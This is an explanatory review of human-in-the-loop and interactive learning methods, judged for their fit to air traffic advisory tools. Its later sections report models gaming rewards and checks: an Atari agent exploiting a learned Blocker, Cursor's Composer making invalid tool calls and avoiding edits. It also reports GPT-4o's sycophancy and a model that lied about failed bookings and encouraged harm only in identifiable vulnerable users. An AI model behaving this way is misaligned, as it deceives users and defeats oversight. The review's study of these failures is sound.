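Many robot-gated methods call for help when uncertainty exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows two ways this fails in a driving simulator. In one scene, the car in front suddenly turned right, and the researchers judged that the learner needed help, but its uncertainty stayed below the threshold. In another, a more skilled learner called for help at a bend it could handle safely because its uncertainty rose above the threshold.

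The method measures whether the networks disagree, so it can miss errors that they all make. Suppose five networks learned from drives in which the car ahead always kept its lane. When the car ahead turns, all five may propose driving straight on, which would cause a crash even though their disagreement is close to zero. The networks also agree more with experience, so a situation that the learner has met many times stops triggering calls, even if the learner still acts differently from the expert.

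Liu and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger and found that its risk estimates tended to drift as a task progressed. With a fixed threshold, it gave too many false alarms at the start of a task and missed failures towards the end.

Cai and colleagues' alternative, the *Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (AIM), learns a score for how likely the expert is to step in. AIM trains the score towards −1 for the expert's action in each situation where the expert has acted. If the learner's current policy would do something clearly different there, AIM trains the score for the learner's action towards +1. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions differ from the expert's and the scores fall.

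AIM also passes high scores back to the steps before them. If the score shrinks by a tenth for each step back, a situation three steps before one that scores 1 gets about 0.73, which may be enough to call the expert before the mistake. AIM keeps adjusting the threshold so that only 5% of the learner's stored situations score higher. Once the expert has taken over, the learner gets control back when its proposed action is close enough to the expert's.

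Cai and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Every step counted in human-gated methods, because the expert had to watch, but only the steps that the expert drove counted in robot-gated methods. They measured success as the share of test drives that the learner completed by itself.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Steps of driving in training | Steps driven by the expert | Success |
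|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody; the expert always drives | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 2,000 | 900 | 61% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Monitor, fixed threshold | 3,600 | 2,000 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Monitor | 9,500 | 2,000 | 58% |
| AIM | Monitor, adaptive threshold | 7,700 | 1,900 | 82% |

The expert itself succeeded on 84% of drives. In a second task, finding a way through four rooms, AIM reached 63% using 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% using 2,000. When AIM did not pass scores back in time, its success in the driving task fell to 57%.

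The expert in these experiments was a trained network, not a person. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert acts correctly but acknowledge that people may not.

### Calling for help on a budget

AIM calls for help according to what is happening at the moment. SPARQ, the method in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), instead looks at whether the robot is making progress. The robot asks a question if a measure of progress has fallen by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only a fixed number of questions and must wait for some time after each one.

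In the test, a simulated arm learned to pick up a cube while a program answered its questions. Without help, the arm succeeded 61% of the time. With SPARQ, it succeeded every time and used 13.2% of the budget, compared with 26.6% for a version that asked at every step. But asking at random also led to 100% success and used slightly less of the budget, 12.6%.

The experiment therefore gives no evidence that SPARQ picks better moments to ask than chance would. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest this is because the task is simple and help is about equally useful at any time. The version that asked at every step needed only 1.33 questions per success, so an attempt apparently took little more than one step, which leaves almost no choice about when to ask. SPARQ did spread its questions more evenly than random asking, which might make them less tiring to answer.

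The budget and the waiting time would be useful in any system that relies on busy people. A rule based on progress is less suitable for a controller's tool, because an aircraft flying towards a conflict still makes steady progress towards its exit point. By the time the situation visibly worsens, much of the time for an easy solution has gone.

### Twelve minutes of corrections in three hours

In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to human-gated learning for a task that people find hard to put into rules. A simulated robot arm had to fit a half-metre-square window into an opening with 2 millimetres to spare on each side. Windows jam easily in a gap this small, and installers free them by pulling back slightly, tilting and trying again.

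A skilled operator first recorded 50 demonstrations. The robot then practised for three hours while the same operator watched and took over when it seemed likely to get stuck beyond recovery. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning and received a reward only when the window was properly seated. It chose movements in one-second sequences so that it could learn a whole manoeuvre, such as pulling back and tilting.

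The researchers ran the task with the window either on a rack or at a random position on the ground. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 100 attempts without help after training, and how many minutes the operator spent steering during training.

| Training | Success from rack | Minutes of steering | Success from ground | Minutes of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 12 | 100% | 15 |
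| Full method without takeovers | 87% | 0 | 76% | 0 |
| Full method without warm-up | 90% | 40 | 89% | 28 |
| HIL-SERL, an earlier method with takeovers | 92% | 20 | 82% | 26 |
| Demonstrations only | 78% | 0 | 75% | 0 |

Takeovers helped most once the window was in the opening, where mistakes were hardest to undo. In the trials from the ground, the policy trained without takeovers always got the window into the opening after picking it up, but then seated it only 81% of the time.

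The warm-up was a period of about 17 minutes in which the robot practised but the policy did not change. The system had so far learned only from demonstrations, so it could not yet judge the situations that the robot's own mistakes created. Collecting examples of these situations first made the later updates more stable. In the trials from the rack, the warm-up cut the operator's steering time from 40 minutes to 12.

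The 12-minute figure leaves out most of the operator's time. The operator attended the full three hours, and the 50 demonstrations, at no more than a minute each, took up to 50 minutes more. The rule that Cai and colleagues used for human-gated methods would give a figure of three hours.

Each row also comes from a single training session. Jin and colleagues explain that they could not simply repeat sessions to measure the variation, because an operator's timing and fatigue change between sessions. The differences between methods may therefore partly reflect how the operator worked in each session. Jin and colleagues make no claim about physical robots, which would face worn surfaces, imperfect suction and sensor delays.

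### How a system forgets, and how to limit it

A network that trains only on recent corrections can lose earlier skills. Training adjusts the same internal numbers for every situation, so changes that help with jammed windows may worsen how the robot picks up a window. Researchers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*.

DAgger and the 2023 monitor avoid it by retraining on all the data each time. But as the dataset grows, each new correction makes up a smaller share of it. Jin and colleagues instead draw half of every training batch from the original demonstrations and half from practice, which includes the operator's corrections.

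If the 50 demonstrations last 30 seconds each, they contain 15,000 steps at ten steps per second, compared with about 108,000 from three hours of practice. If the system drew batches of 256 steps at random from all the data, about 31 steps in each batch would come from demonstrations. The fixed proportions raise that to 128. The operator's 12 minutes of corrections amount to 7,200 steps, so they supply about nine of the other 128 steps in each batch. The study did not test other proportions, so it does not show how much the mixing contributed to the result.

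Engineers can also stop parts of the system from changing. Jin and colleagues froze the network that processes camera images, and Sirius-Fleet freezes its prediction model. New corrections can then change how the robot responds to a scene without changing how it represents the scene.

Old demonstrations are a safeguard only while they are still correct. If an airport changed its arrival routes, a tool trained this way would keep learning the old routes from half of every batch. Someone would have to find and remove the outdated examples.

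### Which results came from real people

Programs supplied the corrections in Fleet-DAgger's simulations and in all the AIM and SPARQ experiments. In total, about a dozen people at most supplied them for the block-pushing arms, the two monitoring systems from Liu's group, and the window task, where the operator steered a simulated robot.

Fleet-DAgger is the only one of these methods that researchers tested with both programs and people as supervisors, and its advantage was much smaller with people. The task and the robots also changed, so the switch to people may not fully explain the difference. The large savings reported for AIM still need to be tested with human experts, who, unlike a program, take time to answer, get tired and may answer the same question differently.

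### Aircraft cannot stop and wait

When a robot arm runs into a problem, it can usually stop and wait for someone to come. Fleet-DAgger depends on this, and early in training it deliberately leaves failed robots idle. An aircraft has to keep flying. A controller can have it circle, but that requires an instruction, a clear block of airspace and extra fuel.

In the earlier example, two aircraft on crossing tracks at 480 knots are about 5.2 minutes from their closest point and approach each other at 11.3 nautical miles a minute. If a tool calls for help and the controller takes 30 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks by 5.7 miles, which is more than the required separation of 5 miles. Delay also means larger turns. At first, the eastbound aircraft can keep 5 miles clear by turning about 6 degrees to pass in front or 14 degrees to pass behind. Three minutes later, it needs to turn about 14 degrees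 to pass in front or 33 degrees to pass behind.

However, an air traffic tool would have more warning than a robot gripping a part. A program can often predict a conflict several minutes ahead from the aircraft's courses and speeds, so the tool could ask the controller while small turns could still prevent the conflict. It would need to ask early enough for the controller to notice, understand the situation, decide and speak to the pilot. If no answer came in time, it would need a safe default, such as stopping a climb below the other aircraft's level.

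Requests for help would also tend to arrive together. If 100 robots each need help 5% of the time, independently of one another, ten helpers are too few only about 1% of the time. If something raises each robot's need to 15%, ten helpers are too few about 90% of the time. A line of thunderstorms could cause such a rise in an air traffic sector, because it affects many aircraft at once and every diversion creates new conflicts. Hoque and colleagues assume that their robots work independently and that helpers are interchangeable, understand each situation at once and lose no time switching. Controllers certified for one facility cannot simply help at another, and they need time to take in unfamiliar traffic.

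Liu's group says both of its systems suit slow manipulation tasks, in which a person can easily correct an error by steering the arm. An air traffic tool could make some errors that leave no time for a person to correct them.

The systems from Liu's group treat the moments before a takeover as failures, and AIM trains its score to count any clear difference from the expert as a reason to ask for help. But a controller may replace a safe heading just because they prefer another. A monitor trained on such overrides would learn to call for help when the advice was merely unfamiliar. Developers could reduce this problem by calculating whether the rejected heading would have kept the aircraft apart with enough margin, and counting the override as a failure only if it would not have.

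With that check, learning from interventions could suit an advisory tool well. The robot systems needed a first round in which someone watched everything, and controllers already watch all their traffic. Developers could train a monitor on recorded overrides, then run it for months without showing its warnings to anyone. Before anyone relied on it, they could compare those warnings with what controllers did to see how many dangerous headings it missed.

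## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

A robot arm that jams a window can pull back and try again. In most of the theory of learning in operation, the guarantees hold only if the learner can recover from every mistake. Some recent work drops that assumption and lets the learner ask an expert for help instead. Other work examines what happens when the expert is expensive, absent or busy.

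### What regret leaves out

In online learning, a program makes a decision in every round and learns as it goes, so mistakes made while learning count against it. Theorists measure its performance by *regret*, the gap between its total score and that of a benchmark, usually the best single policy it could have followed throughout. If the program makes 1,300 mistakes and that policy makes 300, the regret is 1,000.

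The usual goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average per round approaches zero. Many algorithms have a regret of roughly √T, which means about 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. The average falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the total rises tenfold. That is fine for a program that recommends films, but it gives no protection when a single mistake could cause a collision.

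Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that such algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works. The standard measure, regret, also does not capture lasting damage, because it compares the program with the benchmark on the same sequence of situations, even if the program's own actions led to them. If a tool steers an aircraft into a position where every remaining option is bad, the benchmark has to choose from the same bad options, so the tool's regret does not grow. Reinforcement learning theory does allow actions to have lasting effects, but it typically assumes that no effect is irreversible or that the program regularly returns to the start.

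### Chances that multiply

In each round of Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, the program observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for the round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. The program is designed to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of completing the whole task without a catastrophe.

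Multiplying payoffs across rounds can turn small shortfalls into a large one. With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A payoff of 0.9999 raises it to 90%, and 0.99999 to 99%. If we added the payoffs instead, 0.999 per round would score 999 out of a possible 1,000. A tool that gave advice every ten seconds would complete 1,000 rounds in less than three hours. Because no payoff is above 1, later rounds cannot make up for a bad one, and a single round at 0.5 halves the final figure.

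Regret in this model is the mentor's product minus the program's. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.98 and the program with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.03. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as T grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the program asks a question to approach zero.

The total risk is lower for tasks planned to run longer, but it never falls during a task, because risks already taken still count. A program that will run for a million rounds therefore has to follow stricter rules from the start than one that will run for a thousand.

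The program never observes its payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. After an uneventful round, nobody can tell whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

### Small risks in too many places

Without a limit on the complexity of the mentor's policy, no algorithm can meet both goals in every case. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, either the rate of asking never falls to zero or catastrophe becomes almost certain as T grows, even if the mentor would always avoid catastrophe.

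The proof represents each situation as a point on a line from 0 to 1 and allows two actions. It divides the line into many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which peaks in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about which action is safe in the next.

Suppose the program runs for a million rounds and asks 10,000 questions, and the line has 100,000 sections. The program can ask about no more than a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so about 450,000 of its actions will be wrong. With the steepest risk that the construction allows, each wrong action has, on average, a one in 400,000 chance of causing catastrophe, which leaves about a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. With a billion rounds, a million questions and 30 million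 sections, that chance falls to about 2%.

This result shows that no guarantee can hold for every possible mentor. We can't use it to predict how real systems will perform, because experts do not choose safe actions at random from one situation to the next.

### When a program can learn the mentor's policy

The result is different if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which every possible pattern of answers matches some policy in the class. For example, one class contains a policy for every threshold, and each policy turns the aircraft if the predicted gap is below its threshold. With a single gap, either answer is possible. With two different gaps, such as 4 and 6 miles, no threshold turns the aircraft at the larger gap but not at the smaller one, so the VC dimension of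 this class is 1. The class of policies in the negative result can fit any pattern of answers across any number of sections, so its VC dimension is infinite.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are *smooth*, meaning that they are not too concentrated in any small range. Otherwise an opponent could keep presenting gaps ever closer to the threshold, forcing the program to guess each time. Coping with such an opponent requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite even for the simple threshold rule.

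If either condition holds, both the regret and the rate of asking tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a two-part algorithm.

The first is a version of *Hedge*, a standard learning method. It gives each candidate policy a weight, then picks one at random to propose an action, favouring those with more weight. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate whose action would have differed from the mentor's. This limits how often the proposals differ from the mentor's choices.

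The second part limits the harm from each wrong proposal. Before acting, the program checks whether the mentor has chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks the mentor for help and does what the mentor does.

The extra risk is then at most the number of wrong actions multiplied by the risk each one adds. With 20 wrong actions that each add at most 0.001, the total is at most 0.02. The program can halve the risk per mistake by halving the distance at which it treats two situations as similar, but it must then ask more questions to cover the same range. If n numbers describe a situation, the program may need 2^n times as many questions, which is twice as many for n = 1 and 1,024 times as many for n = 10.

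The proof sets this distance according to T, so that the risk per mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. For n = 1, regret falls roughly as T^(−1/3) and the number of questions grows as T^(5/6). If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million rounds would give a regret of 0.01 and require 100,000 questions, an average of one every ten rounds.

The random questions also check situations that look familiar, where the robot monitors could miss an error that all their networks shared.

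### What counts as a similar situation

The guarantee depends on an assumption called *local generalisation*. If the program borrows the mentor's action from a similar situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe must change by at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of X-rays that show spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good description of the images would have to place the two images far apart.

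The mentor may choose different actions in similar situations, as controllers do when a conflict has several safe solutions, provided that an action borrowed from one situation is almost as safe in the other. This assumption fails if the description of the situation omits something important. For example, two traffic pictures may have identical positions and speeds, but in one a military area ahead has just become active. A program that has no information about the area would treat a heading that was safe yesterday as approved.

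The program does not need a full description of this kind, but it must measure how far its current situation is from the nearest relevant answer. That amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which the 2025 paper calls a major open problem. The program must also be given the class of policies and observe everything relevant.

The mentor must answer every question immediately and follow a fixed policy. The policy can be imperfect, but then the program is only about as safe as the mentor. Most controllers in MAHALO varied their solutions, so a fixed policy probably does not describe them well. A mistaken answer could do lasting harm because the program stores it and then treats the same action as approved in similar situations. Only a random question could reveal the error in those situations.

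Each answer is a live update because it can change the program's next action. A proof replaces a separate test, and it protects people only as far as its assumptions are true.

### Actions that change later situations

A tool could avoid catastrophe by refusing to let any aircraft depart, so the 2025 paper also requires the program to do useful work, measured by a reward. In the paper's setting, some actions permanently prevent the program from reaching better situations, and nobody resets it.

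A choice the paper calls "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. By the standard measure, a program that ends up in Hell has no further regret, because all actions there are equally bad. The paper instead compares the program with the mentor when both start from the same place and follow their own paths. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the program does not, the regret over T rounds is T − 1, almost the largest possible.

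Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm with the earlier catastrophe guarantee also earns almost as much reward as the mentor, without modification. The algorithm never observes payoffs, so its guarantee covers every admissible payoff at once, including payoffs that measure the chance of moving into a particular group of situations. The algorithm must therefore pass through much the same situations as the mentor would. Over T rounds, the lost reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model. If that regret were 0.01 over a million rounds, the algorithm would lose at most about 10,000 of a possible million units of reward.

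The drawback is the number of questions, which grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows this growth, ignoring the other factors in the bound.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of rounds with a question, over a million rounds | Rounds before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 25 | 77% | 10^52 |

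Describing two aircraft by position, level, heading and speed already takes ten numbers. The bounds are worst-case upper limits, and a real system might need far fewer questions, but the guarantee gives little practical assurance for a busy sector. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that the bounds barely improve on asking at a constant rate when n, the count of such numbers, is large. They suggest starting with an existing data set so that the mentor would not have to cover every kind of situation during operation. They also acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available.

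### Four hours of blocking in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a program learn Atari games and block every catastrophic action before it took effect. The person sent a safe action to the game instead, and the program received a penalty. After about four hours of this human work, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the rest of the training.

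Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In *Pong*, the player's paddle must not come near the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in *Road Runner*, the player must not die on the first level. A person could prevent each of these outcomes at the last moment without being good at the game. The researchers also slowed the games so the person could keep up.

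In each game, a program without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw the program, there were none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. But at that rate, the chance of getting through 10,000 frames without a death is again only about 37%.

An earlier version of the *Road Runner* Blocker failed more seriously. The program could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. At first the Blocker prevented this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen and let its pursuer, the Coyote, kill it. The Blocker apparently did not recognise the danger in this unusual position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which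 reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

The theory assumes that a program can always detect an unfamiliar situation, and this failure shows how strong that assumption is. It also shows a danger in putting a learned safeguard around a system that is still learning. The Blocker stayed the same while the program tried millions of actions, and the program was likely to learn to use any gap that led to more points.

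Giving the program a large penalty for each catastrophe, without blocking, did not work either. Its catastrophe rate never settled at zero. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted the catastrophes that a trained *Pong* program attempted while the Blocker was in place. It attempted about 1.2 per 100 games as long as it kept learning, and none when they stopped the learning and made it always take its most probable action. The program had probably lost a safe habit it had already learned, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

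### Why safer systems take longer to supervise

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs by multiplying the seconds needed to check one action, the number of actions the person sees for each attempted catastrophe, and the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For *Pong*, this comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The figure of 166 is low because a beginner attempts catastrophes often. Once the program had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one catastrophe in every 100,000 actions. Collecting 120 examples from such a program would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days without a break. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimate that collecting examples would take at least a year, because a program might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could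 fall from.

An air traffic tool would have to be good before it was used on real traffic, so it would start with the higher figure. If one proposal in 100,000 were dangerous and the tool made one every ten seconds, a single working position would need almost four years of continuous use to produce 120 examples. Developers would do better to look for dangerous proposals in a simulator. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggest using programs to seek out catastrophes early, and calling the person only when the system is near danger or in an unfamiliar situation. They add that a rule for calling the person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

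### An expert who charges for every answer

The catastrophe model has no penalty for asking the mentor, although asking less often is a goal. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2026) assigns a penalty to each question and each wrong answer. Its system starts with no data and has to assign each new case to a category. If it guesses, it gets no feedback on whether the guess was right.

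One of their methods asks the expert about any case outside the regions that the expert's earlier answers enclose. Suppose one number describes each case, and the expert has put the cases at 2 and 4 in the same category. The system puts a case at 3 there too, but asks about a case at 4.5. If each category forms a single region without holes or dents, the system is never wrong, and its regret comes only from asking.

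That regret grows at most as (log T)^d, where T is the number of cases and d is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, this is about 14 for a million cases in one dimension, 190 in two and 2,600 in three. In six dimensions it exceeds a million, so the bound no longer guarantees any saving. For problems like this, the researchers offer another version that guesses more often and can be wrong.

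The promise of no errors fails if cases between two members of a category can fall outside it. Suppose a tool describes two crossing aircraft by how many miles one passes in front of the other, with negative numbers for passing behind. The expert says that no action is needed at 8 or at −8, so the system concludes that none is needed at 0, where the aircraft collide. To prevent this, someone would have to define "passes in front" and "passes behind" as separate categories before the system started.

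The cases must also come independently from a fixed distribution. If an opponent could always choose a case close to a boundary, the system would have to keep asking for help or making errors. Each traffic situation depends heavily on the one before, so traffic does not meet the independence requirement, even though no opponent is choosing the cases.

### Experts who come and go

In *learning to defer*, a system learns when to answer a case itself and when to pass it to an expert. Developers usually train the system offline, on data that contain the right answer and every expert's answer to each case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while in use, as experts start and finish shifts and their reliability changes, for example because of fatigue.

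In each round, the system can give its own answer or choose an expert on duty. It finds out only whether the answer it used was correct, so it occasionally has to try an option it does not consider best. Under several technical assumptions, its regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, that is a regret of 10,000 over a million rounds, or 1%.

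The measure here is ordinary regret, which adds up mistakes and assumes that the system can recover from them. Trying an option at random is reasonable when sorting documents, but not when choosing headings for aircraft. The benchmark is also limited to the same experts on duty. If nobody is available at night, both the system and the benchmark must answer alone and may make errors equally often. Low regret then shows that the system uses the available experts well, but not that there are enough of them.

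### Experts with a queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds waiting time. A language model answers each question and gives a confidence level. The system then either accepts the answer or queues the question for human experts, who are assumed to be always right. The system learns how accurate the language model is at each confidence level only from the questions it sends to the experts, and only after they answer.

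Under the best policy, the system weighs the expected harm of a wrong answer to each question against the downsides of asking for help, which include delaying later questions. As the queue grows, the system tolerates a higher chance of error before it asks. When the queue is full, it has to accept the language model's answer.

The algorithm starts by treating the language model as unreliable at every confidence level, and relaxes this assumption as evidence comes in. A version that used the plain average of past results did worse. A few early successes could lead it to stop asking for help at a confidence level, and it then received no further answers that might have corrected its estimate.

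The researchers tested the algorithm on mathematical and medical questions. One question arrived each round, and the experts could answer at most about 35% of them. On the medical questions, the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. The larger of the two main language models was right only 79% of the time even when all its sampled answers agreed. A system that treated the confidence scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning version.

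The penalties in these tests suit errors that people can correct. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a question to the experts, and 0.03 for each round of waiting. By the researchers' formula, the best policy would never ask about an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being right, even with an empty queue. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 1,000 would raise that limit to 99.97%. The system would then try to ask about almost everything, but the experts would still answer only 0.35 questions per round.

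### Ten questions an hour for an expert who can take six

Suppose an air traffic system generates ten questions an hour and its expert can answer six. The backlog grows by four questions an hour and reaches 32 by the end of an eight-hour shift, when a new question would wait more than five hours. Limiting the queue to three questions would keep the wait to about half an hour, but the system would have to turn away four questions an hour. Half an hour would also be too long for two aircraft on crossing tracks, which may have only five minutes.

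How to handle the other four depends on why the system asked. If the controller has already dealt with the traffic and the answer would only help the system learn, the system can save the question for a quiet period or drop it, which leaves the case unlabeled. If the system needs the answer before it acts, it must have another safe course of action ready.

Acting on its own best guess could be a poor choice for the system. At four guesses an hour, it would make 1,000 in 250 hours. If each has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it throughout is the same 37% as before. A safe default, such as stopping a climb, or a simple backup controller that engineers have verified in advance, might raise the chance to 0.99999 per case and 99% overall. The default will often cause delay, and an operator who can't accept the delay must find a second expert or let less traffic into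 the sector.

The expert's six answers should go to the questions where an error would do the most harm, not to the first six that arrive. Saketos and colleagues treat every wrong answer as equally harmful, so their policy would rank questions only by how likely the system is to be wrong. Suppose a heading has a 20% chance of being too wide, and having to correct it counts as 1 unit of harm, while a climb has a 1% chance of causing an accident that counts as 1,000. The expected harm is 0.2 for the heading and 10 for the climb, so the expert should be asked about the climb first, even though the system is more confident about it.

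Reducing the demand to six questions an hour would not be enough for urgent ones, because they do not arrive evenly spaced. If five an hour arrive at random and each takes the expert ten minutes, the average wait before the expert starts is 25 minutes. At one question an hour, the average wait is about a minute. An expert who must respond quickly therefore has to be free most of the time.

The system will also ask most often when it is new, because almost every situation is unfamiliar. The proof that it will ask less often over time assumes that the mentor answers every question, so it does not apply when four in ten go unanswered. An operator could instead introduce the system in light traffic, where it asks well under six questions an hour, and extend its use only as the measured rate of asking falls.

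## When a deployed model is trained on its users' reactions

Companies that run consumer AI products seldom have to ration questions to an expert, because millions of people react to the output as they use it. They rate a chatbot's reply, for example, or accept a line of code and delete it later. Most errors also do little harm, since a programmer who sees a bad suggestion can ignore it. Air traffic control has few users, and some errors there are very harmful, so experience with consumer products can't establish that learning from live feedback would be safe there, but it does show how feedback can mislead when a model trains on a lot of it.

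### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, OpenAI added these marks to the rewards it used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of good advice. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

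The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was a versioned update, and OpenAI had tested it before release. The tests on stored questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the users' response.

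The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a model trained partly on their ratings will flatter them and also score well in the trial. A test of a new version needs at least one measure that was not used to train it.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the model's metrics look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

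### Cursor's two-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with a model called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning on which suggestions users accept and reject.

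In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The training method uses the results of a model's own choices to estimate how to improve it, so each update makes the earlier data out of date. Cursor deals with this by releasing a new version and collecting the next batch of reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain mentions no separate test before each release, so these look like live updates.

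The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users with the same amount of work would have accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer bad ones to ignore. Jain reports no gaming of the reward.

Cursor did find gaming when it applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor runs each new version through a set of coding tests before release, so users receive versioned updates, several a day. In a comparison conducted among users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

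Composer uses tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. The model began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the share of replies with edits was falling. Models can also game rewards that don't come from human feedback. Cursor reports that the later Composer 2.5 found unexpected ways to earn reward on artificial coding tasks.

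Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to hide in live use, because users notice when a model fails them and each complaint works as a bug report. Relying on complaints is a reasonable way to find faults in a code editor, but an air traffic provider could not do so, because faulty advice might cause harm before anyone noticed the fault.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

At both companies, the feedback had a flaw that affected users in general. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only a few users give misleading feedback, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

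The researchers started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second model played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the first model on these ratings. In one setting, users asked for a booking but could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the failure got bad ratings. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing.

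For the therapy chatbot, the researchers then made most users reward sound advice and only 2% reward agreement. The trained model gave sound advice to most people but encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2%, whom it could recognise from their background descriptions. Even if the model harmed all of those users, a score averaged over everyone would change by at most two percentage points, and a random check of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of theirs. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored the same as before training.

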